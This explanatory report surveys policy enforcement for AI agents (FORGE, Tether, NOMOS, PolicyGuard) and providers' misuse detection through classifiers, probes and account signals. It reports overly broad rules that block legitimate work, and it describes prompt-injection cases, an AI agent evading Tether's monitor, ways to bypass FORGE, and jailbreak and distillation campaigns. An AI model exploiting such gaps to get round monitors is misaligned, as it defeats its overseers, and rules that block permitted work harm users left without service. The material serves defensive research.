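Companies often divide a job among agents, so the agent that makes a harmful call may never have received the text that caused it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph. It links an event to a later one if the first may have influenced the second. When a model produces a message, for instance, FORGE links it to everything in the history that the model received.

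Operators write FORGE's rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. Suppose the shop wants to stop customer records from leaking to strangers:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).
Deny(a)    :- SendToStranger(a), Tainted(a), Private(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event tainted if it depends on a tainted event, so taint spreads through any number of dependencies.

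Suppose one agent reads a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions and sends a summary to a second agent. The second agent looks up a customer record and asks a third to email the details to an unknown address. The third agent never received the document, but its email depends on the document through two messages and on the customer record through one, so FORGE denies the email. An agent doing unrelated work at the same time isn't affected, because no link connects its events to the document.

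The graph can also show whether a required step happened at the right point. In one case study, a coding agent may publish its code only if a security scan has passed after every edit. A scan that ran before an edit doesn't count, because it can't have depended on that edit.

Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses the side effects of drugs. The agent that queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database must first get approval, which covers only its current session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. All the final answers were correct in both conditions. Mean runtime rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE because blocked agents had to go back for approval.

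A test closer to the shop used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The retail rules require an agent to read an order's details before changing it, and lock the order once a return has gone through. Three models attempted 164 tasks four times each, with and without FORGE. Enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, probably because a denied agent learns what it did wrong and can correct it. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks. Checks took a median of 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor when 32 agents ran at once.

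### Running a command before deciding

FORGE and Sapien work best when a tool call states what it will do, which a call to run the shop's "reconcile orders" script does not. Tether deals with this by running the command in isolation and observing its effects:

1. Tether places a disposable layer over the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into the layer.
2. Tether runs the command and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a network.
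3. A local proxy, a program that sits between the command and the network, holds each outgoing request before it leaves the machine.
4. Tether translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats that as a copy.
5. The policy engine checks those actions against the rules and the current labels. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

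Network requests can't wait until the command ends, because a program may need the reply to continue. Tether therefore holds each request, checks it against everything the command has done so far, and then forwards or drops it. Tether can't take back a forwarded request if the same command later breaks a rule.

The translation in step 4 is deliberately cautious. For example, a script might read the inventory and then write an unrelated greeting to another file. System calls don't show how the program used what it read, so Tether marks the greeting Sensitive. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real copy.

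### What Tether's perfect score covers

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained a violation within its scope. It wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3%) on the first benchmark and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) on the second. The researchers compared it with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which a second model reviews proposed actions:

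| Monitor | Violating runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours Tether because the test includes only runs that Tether can handle. Every action in these runs had to run in the foreground, be something Tether could record, and fit one of the 11 kinds of action. This excludes background programs and database queries. Tether can detect both and block them entirely, but it can't yet distinguish harmless database queries from harmful ones. That is a serious gap for the shop, whose order data is in a database.

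Tether also can't judge the meaning of content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is a good one. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of runs on the first benchmark and 22.1% on the second require that kind of judgement. The perfect score therefore shows that Tether reliably enforces rules about files, networks and privileges when it can observe the relevant actions, but not that it would stop most harmful runs.

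The false positive rates may also be optimistic, because the researchers used a language model to draft the policy, tried it on benchmark runs, and revised it until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. A company with a new policy and unfamiliar tasks will probably see more false alarms at first. Of the 74 false alarms in the test, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved websites that the task hadn't listed. The researchers consider those 57 denials correct. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files even if the agent isn't looking for them. Because the test used recorded runs, it couldn't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to finish its work.

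### When labels block legitimate work

An agent's label rises when it reads something confidential, and ordinary work never lowers it. After a few hours, an agent may have read so much that the rules forbid almost everything useful, a problem researchers call label creep. If the shop's agent kept one context all day, reading one customer's address in the morning could stop it from writing to anyone else in the afternoon. Starting a fresh context for each customer would solve that particular problem.

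*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports simulations that varied the number of agents, their connections and their tools. The labels blocked some useful work in every simulated layout, though the amount was closely associated with some features of the layout (correlations of up to 0.96).

More precise tracking can help. FIDES, an earlier system, labels the agent's whole context, so that after reading an untrusted document the agent can take no consequential action. Palumbo and colleagues compared that policy with one that traces each argument separately. Under theirs, an agent that has read an untrusted document may still send an email if the address came from the user's own request. They tested both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a much older model than those now in use:

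| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Label on the whole context (FIDES) | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Separate tracing of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Tracing arguments gave almost the same protection and nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, but the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than without enforcement.

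Other researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces one such method, NeuroTaint. In 140 test cases where no data had flowed from source to destination, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged one and FIDES flagged 94. But in 14 other harmless cases, where several sources covered similar topics, NeuroTaint flagged all 14 and FIDES flagged 9. The method in *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels in a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. Operators who use such methods lose some certainty, because a label removed by mistake can let confidential data out.

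The remaining option is controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases specified confidential information, from endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The shop might declassify the answer to "has this parcel arrived?" while keeping the address confidential. Ordinary code or an employee should make that decision, because an agent that could remove labels could be persuaded to remove them.

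### What a proof about a policy guarantees

Tether's main policy has 24 rules, enough that one could undermine another unnoticed. Sistla and colleagues therefore proved seven properties of the policy in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs that Cedar's designers also used. One property is that Secret data never enters the context of an agent that starts without it. Another is that an agent can't gain higher privileges after reading Sensitive or Untrusted data. A language model helps write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model can't make a false statement pass.

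Such a proof covers every possible sequence of actions, of any length and from any starting point that meets the stated conditions, which no amount of testing can do. The analysis tools for Cedar also give mathematical certainty, but only about single requests.

However, the proof relies on the labels being correct. Tether assigns the initial labels by matching file names and locations against a list, and its test policy treats any unmatched file as Public and Trusted. If an employee saves the customer list under an unexpected name, the agent can upload it without violating any of the seven properties.

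The proof also covers only the 11 kinds of action, not whether Tether translates system calls into them correctly. The researchers tested the translation by comparing the labels Tether computed for random chains of file operations with the correct ones, and by having another AI agent try to get around the monitor. That agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version, which, among other gaps, did not track hard links (additional names for the same file). After two rounds of fixes, its success rate fell to zero, though on only ten tasks.

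FORGE's guarantee similarly holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph records every relevant influence. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a program can bypass both the monitor and the graph by opening its own network connection without using the software libraries FORGE monitors.

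## How do written policies become rules, and what do the rules cost in completed tasks?

Companies usually write their policies for employees, in sentences such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." This one comes from the airline part of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer-service tasks on which Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. To enforce the sentence at a gateway, someone has to work through five steps:

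1. Find the tool. Here it is `update_reservation_flights`, which can change both the flights and the cabin class.
2. List the facts needed, in this case the fare class of the booking.
3. Decide where those facts may come from. The airline's booking record is reliable, and the customer's word is not.
4. Write the condition: deny the call if the booking is basic economy.
5. Test the rule on calls that the policy permits and calls that it forbids.

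Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that generated this same rule. Step 5 exposes a mistake in it. Another sentence in the policy lets customers change the cabin on a basic-economy booking, and they need the same tool to do it. A narrower rule would deny the call only if it also changes the flights:

| Proposed change | Does the policy permit it? | First rule | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
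| Economy booking, new flight | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Basic economy, new flight | No | Deny | Deny |
| Basic economy, same flight, higher cabin | Yes | Deny | Allow |
| Basic economy, new flight and higher cabin | Unclear | Deny | Deny |

The last row is unclear because a customer could first upgrade out of basic economy, and a second call to change the flight would then pass both rules. The airline has to decide whether to allow this.

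In a replay of successful runs, the first rule blocked 15 calls that changed only the cabin, and at least four of those calls were legitimate. The researchers' hand-written rule contained the same error, so comparing the two rules could not reveal it.

### Which facts a rule may rely on

NOMOS accepts facts only from the data fields that tools return and the user's own messages, not from anything the agent writes. For example, a booking record can establish the fare class, and a "yes" from the customer can establish consent.

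The agent could be mistaken or repeating an attacker's text. Suppose a banking agent opens a bill that contains the words "the account holder has approved this transfer". If the gateway trusted the agent's summary, the attacker could satisfy the approval rule by writing that sentence. Yu and colleagues tested 144 attacks with false claims of this kind. The agent tried to make the attacker's call in 61 of them, and NOMOS refused it each time.

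Attackers can also manipulate the data fields that rules rely on. One of the banking rules allows payments to anyone in the transaction history, so an attacker could become an allowed recipient by sending the account holder a small sum. The tests did not cover this attack.

The fact a rule needs may also be missing. In that case, a NOMOS rule that forbids something lets the call through, much as Cedar skipped the shop's 30-day rule when the delivery date was missing. A rule that requires something blocks the call, so NOMOS writes rules about consent and authorization as requirements.

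The reading of an ambiguous policy can greatly change the measured violation rate. The airline's policy requires explicit confirmation before any change to the database. An agent without enforcement broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover a list of announced changes.

### Four rules written by hand

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied what happens when the airline's tools allow everything. They ran the 50 airline tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so an operator who looked only for error messages would have missed them.

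The researchers then wrote four short checks, which they call gates. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. They judged a rejection correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the rejected call:

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
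| Read first | Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Removing bags or charging the wrong price for them | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passengers | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

With the gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 750 new runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

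Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The gates helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Because the cancellation gate looked up the facts in the database, agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without them.

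The paper credits almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, but the evidence for that is mixed. When the researchers removed it from a larger set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. The cancellation gate was the only one that clearly helped, but it may not account for the whole gain.

The gates failed in several ways:

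- The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, although it is as deterministic as the cancellation gate.
- In one task the agent kept running into a rejection and never found a permitted alternative, so it failed all five runs.
- In a test on eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 of 64. The retail tools already refuse forbidden calls, so the gates had little to add, and a bug in one blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.
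- On another benchmark, which tests sequences of function calls, a gate found nothing to reject in 200 cases.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero. They also tested the gates on the same tasks throughout and did not check whether clearer instructions to the agent would have worked as well.

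### Rules that a model writes and software checks

Writing rules by hand takes time, and a long policy may need dozens of them. NOMOS has a language model read the policy five times and propose rules, choosing conditions from a list that a person prepared. Ordinary code then checks each proposal against the tool definitions, and a vote drops proposals that appeared in only a minority of the readings.

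In the retail test, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the user was authenticated. No conversation could have started under this rule. The checking code removed the two lookup tools from it. Of 79 proposals for the airline, 29 had similar structural defects, and 10 rules remained after the checks, the vote and the merging of duplicates. Without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

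Such checks don't detect whether a working rule has the wrong meaning. In a telecom test, the policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model reversed this, producing a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. NOMOS flags a rule only when that share reaches 90%, so it missed the smaller error in the basic-economy rule.

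*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using mathematical proof. The system asks the user about unclear points, then generates a Python function that enforces the policy and a set of formal conditions that the function must satisfy. It tests the function, and a program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. But a model writes both, so the same misunderstanding can appear in each and the proof will still succeed. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions by hand.

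Enforcement can also fail when the agent runs, because a model extracts the facts the function needs from the agent's data. If that model misread a $480 refund as $48, a proven $100 limit would not block it.

Amazon's AgentCore can also turn plain English into Cedar rules. AWS first checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments. It then uses Cedar's analysis tools to look for rules that allow everything, deny everything or can never apply. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers can now import whole policy documents.

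A rule can pass all these checks and still grant access to the wrong people. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets band members download an unreleased album. If the rule checks only whether a user has the role "band member", members of every other band can download it too. AutoCedar tries to prevent this by having a reviewer approve each definition and condition before a model writes the final policy. In 200 test cases, 89% of its policies permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The reviewer can be a person or another model, but a second model may misread the requirements in the same way as the first.

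### Policies left in plain English

Some requirements are hard to write as a condition in code. *PROBE* (2026) describes a flight-booking test with 20 policies. Code can check 16 of them, but a model has to judge the other four, such as whether the agent mentioned a premium option. Even when code could check a requirement, the tool call alone may not contain the evidence. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

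Suppose half of all booking calls follow a customer's confirmation and half do not, and the calls are otherwise identical. A check that uses only the call can at best give each one a 50% chance of being allowed, for a mean squared error of 0.25. A check that also uses the conversation could reduce the error to zero. Kang and colleagues prove that, in general, the error added by checking the call alone equals the average variance, among identical calls, in the probability that a call is compliant given its history.

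PolicyGuard therefore has a second model read the conversation, the policy and a checklist before each call that would change something. It allows the call or blocks it and explains what is missing. The researchers compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into Python checks on a call's arguments. These are the shares of the 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts:

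| Agent's model | No enforcement | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Each task counts for two points, so Sonnet's gain from PolicyGuard is three tasks. The results for individual models are uncertain, but the results for all three together support a real improvement. The gain on retail and telecom tasks was only about one point. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change, because the second model could no longer distinguish legitimate changes from forbidden ones.

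A model's judgement can also be wrong, and an attacker can try to influence it. Without an attack, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard reliably refused all 24 requests that broke the policy. When the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, it reliably refused 21. PolicyGuard also doesn't check what the agent says, so an agent could promise a refund without calling any tool.

It is also slower. In the version Yu and colleagues built, an average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds under NOMOS. The difference in task success was not significant.

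Google sells a service based on the same idea. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, an operator writes rules in English and a model applies them without translating them into code. The model checks each proposed tool call against the rules, the conversation and the user's request, and gives a reason for its decision. By default, it also denies calls that don't match what the user asked for, such as sending an email when the user wanted a calendar summary.

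One of Google's sample rules is "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." Ordinary code can compare two numbers faster than a model and without error, so the shop should keep its $100 limit in Cedar. A model would be more useful for a rule such as "refund a damaged item only if the customer has described the damage". Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode, similar to AgentCore's log-only mode, in which the shop could count wrong verdicts before relying on the rule. The service doesn't support streamed responses, in which text appears as the model generates it, so customers would wait for each complete reply.

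### Why enforcement helps in some tests and hurts in others

Enforcement raised task success in some tests and lowered it sharply in others:

| Rules and test | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| NOMOS, airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| NOMOS, travel assistant | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| NOMOS, banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
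| NOMOS, office files and email | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| NOMOS, Slack messages | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The last four rows come from AgentDojo runs with no attack under way and with policies the researchers wrote. Every request in those runs was legitimate, so the rules could hardly improve the results and could easily block useful work. The airline tasks include many forbidden requests. Making a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong state, which already counts as a failure, so blocking the change can turn that failure into a success.

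The Slack result also depends on what the rules can tell apart. NOMOS allowed the agent to open links and send messages only if the user had named the link or recipient. This stopped every attack, whereas 70.5% succeeded without it. But if a user asks the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted, the link comes from a message, just as an attacker's would, so the rule blocks it too. In banking, NOMOS likewise blocked a payment when the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill. FIDES blocked legitimate work for a similar reason.

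In retail, the overall success rate includes runs in which the agent broke the policy. Without rules, 52 of the 239 successful runs did so, compared with 11 of 229 with NOMOS. The share of all runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain disappears if one "yes" from the user can approve several changes.

Task completion also depends on what the system does after a denial. When VeriGuard ended the whole task at the first violation, agents under attack completed none of their tasks. When it blocked only the offending tool call and prompted the agents for a new plan, they completed 63.3%.

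The airline gains may not carry over to other businesses. In 24 of the 50 tasks the right answer is to refuse, so an agent that changes almost nothing can still score well. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, NOMOS raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the agent's changes in 250 runs fell from 413 to 28. PolicyGuard's gain with GPT 5.4 came entirely from tasks where the agent should refuse. On tasks that required a change, reliable success stayed at 19.2%.

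A high blocking rate can mislead. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into Cedar, then replayed recorded runs against the rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The paper presents this as evidence of wide coverage, but it did not measure task success, and rules that blocked all useful work would score even higher. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation first. A replay can't show whether a live agent would have learned to do both.

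The shop should therefore measure separately how many valid refund requests it pays and how many invalid ones it refuses. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, a rule that wrongly refused 2% of the valid ones would turn away more honest customers than fraudsters.

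## Which signals show that a model is being misused?

To estimate whether a user means harm, model providers have to rely on the text of each exchange, the account's behaviour, and patterns that appear only when they compare many accounts. An API call doesn't include the user's intent, so a gateway can't check it directly, as it can check a refund amount against a $100 limit.

### Classifiers for prompts and responses

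A classifier is a model that reads text and gives it a score, in this case for how likely it is to break the provider's rules. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their training has five steps:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about acceptable content. In the example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
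2. A language model uses the rules to generate many example prompts and responses, some acceptable and some not.
3. The developers add altered versions of the examples and a large pool of harmless text, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag every mention of a chemical.
4. They train a fairly small model to tell acceptable from unacceptable text.
5. They choose a threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, mostly set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

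If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The first version, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each response together with its prompt, because some harmful responses look innocent on their own. It scores the response in small batches as the main model generates it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

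### Why a cheap check comes first

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To save money, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that checks every exchange first and passes suspicious ones to the expensive classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't turn away an honest user, so the first threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every attack.

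In the researchers' first two-stage system, the lighter classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the heavier one and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. If the lighter classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system averages 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 units for running the heavier classifier on everything.

The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. The probe computes a weighted sum of the internal numbers the main model produces while generating a response. This takes roughly 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate model, so the probe adds almost nothing to the total. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which reduces the average computation to 0.055 × 3, or about 0.17 units.

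Only the company that runs the model can use a probe, since the internal numbers never pass through the API. The online shop could instead screen its customers' messages with a separate classifier.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design for Google's models in which the probe alone flags or clears the clear-cut cases, and only those with scores near the threshold get a second check. A harmless request that the probe confidently flags is therefore not rechecked, whereas Anthropic's design rechecks every flagged exchange.

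### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. This means it stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It also needed 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

The latest published version adds only about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic ran it on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring the requests without blocking any, and it would have refused 0.05% of them. Cunningham and colleagues don't report its recall. They had people try to break each system and counted the serious failures, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

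| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

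The cost saving is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain because the last row is based on a single failure. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% in the first row, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

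No tester found a method that made the final system answer all eight questions in detail. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal methods against the version with two classifiers, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Determined users adapt to filters, so a recall figure from one round of testing may not hold in the next.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of the shop's fraud flags fell on honest customers because fraud was rare. Violations may be much rarer in a model provider's traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a violation, and a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In a million requests, the classifier would flag 95 of the 100 violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1 in 106 flags would be correct.

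*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a formula for what a second stage adds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of a violation before any check, multiplied by each stage's recall divided by its false positive rate:

odds after two stages = (1 / 9,999) × (0.95 / 0.01) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 0.90

Odds of 0.90 to 1 mean that about 47% of the remaining flags are correct. But the formula assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. If the second stage simply repeats the first stage's verdict on half the cases it receives, most of the benefit disappears:

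| Arrangement | Violations flagged, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, out of 999,900 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Two stages, independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two stages, the second repeating the first half the time | 93 | 5,049 | 1 in 56 |

A provider may gain little from giving the same model a second prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their external classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. This probably explains why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

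The second stage also lowers recall, from 95% to 90% if the two checks make errors independently, because a violation has to trigger both. The provider can compensate by lowering the first stage's threshold, as Anthropic does.

At these error rates, a single flag may justify withholding one answer, but it's a poor reason to close an account. Several flags on the same account are stronger evidence. If a person sends 100 harmless requests and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%, but the chance of five or more is only 0.3%. The errors often aren't independent, though, and a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day could collect five false flags in a week.

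### Signals from one account

Some misuse leaves almost nothing for a classifier to detect in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that promised human matches and used Claude to play many of them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the conversations showed neither the false advertising nor the charges to users.

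Providers therefore also examine how an account behaves and who appears to own it. Each signal has harmless explanations:

| Signal | What may suggest misuse | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More requests than one person could write | A business runs an automated service |
| Timing | Steady traffic day and night | Its customers live in several time zones |
| Repeated refusals | Someone is testing what gets through | A scientist works on a sensitive subject |
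| Payment | The same card pays for many accounts | One company pays for several teams |
| Identity | A random email address created just before use | The user values privacy |

The shop's refund agent would trigger the first two. A rate limit could cap its traffic, but the number of requests is weak evidence of their purpose.

Identity data is more useful when it links an account to earlier abuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with known hacking groups. In at least one case, someone had reportedly used the account's registration email address to send phishing messages. Anthropic used shared network addresses to link one account to a set it had already banned. That account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

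Payment and identity data don't reveal misuse when an attacker takes over a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic reports that one criminal group used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. The key presumably belonged to a real customer with a valid payment method, so only a change in how it was used could have raised suspicion.

A provider can respond to such signals without immediately banning the account. Anthropic, for example, can require a user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. This lets honest users clear themselves, but they have to hand over identity documents because of a statistical suspicion.

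### Signals across many accounts

The clearest examples of coordinated misuse involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid other companies from covertly distilling theirs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt in which a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on complete, transparent reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

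Anthropic attributed campaigns of this kind to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average. Many legitimate businesses exceed that in a day, so a check on each account's volume could have missed most of the fraudulent ones. In the DeepSeek campaign, the accounts shared payment methods, sent traffic in identical patterns, and coordinated their timing.

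Repetition alone is a poor test of misuse, because the shop's agent sends the same instructions with every model call and thousands of other shops may use similar ones. A provider needs several signals that rarely occur together by chance, such as near-identical prompts from supposedly unrelated accounts that share a payment card.

Once a provider has linked the accounts, it can act against all of them together. Banning them individually achieves little, since one network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI also bans whole networks and removes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week. However, a provider that links accounts wrongly may ban a customer who has done nothing wrong.

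Even a provider's view across all its accounts is incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse the company's models often combine them with websites, social media accounts and sometimes other companies' models. Each provider may therefore see only part of an operation, which is one reason providers share indicators such as network addresses with each other.

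### A blocked grant application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Such work could help researchers develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, yet the work was to take place at a military institute.

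The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, so a purely automatic system would have taken no further action. Anthropic's staff investigated because the subject and the institution together worried them. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

By the end of May, Anthropic had banned the accounts it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the case in September.

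The investigation took less than a month from the block to the bans. The platform had operated for an unknown length of time before the block, so the case doesn't show how quickly Anthropic detects this sort of activity.

### A distillation campaign caught while it was running

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed three campaigns whose prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. The largest involved more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed it to MiniMax from request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and then compared its timing with the company's public product plans.

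Anthropic detected the campaign while MiniMax was still training its unreleased model, so it could watch the operators react when Anthropic released a new model. They redirected nearly half their traffic to the new Anthropic model within 24 hours. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so the time to detection is again unknown.

In response to the three campaigns, Anthropic built classifiers for extraction attempts and tools that detect coordinated accounts. It also shared technical indicators with other companies and tightened its checks on new accounts. In September, it reported that MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect more exchanges.

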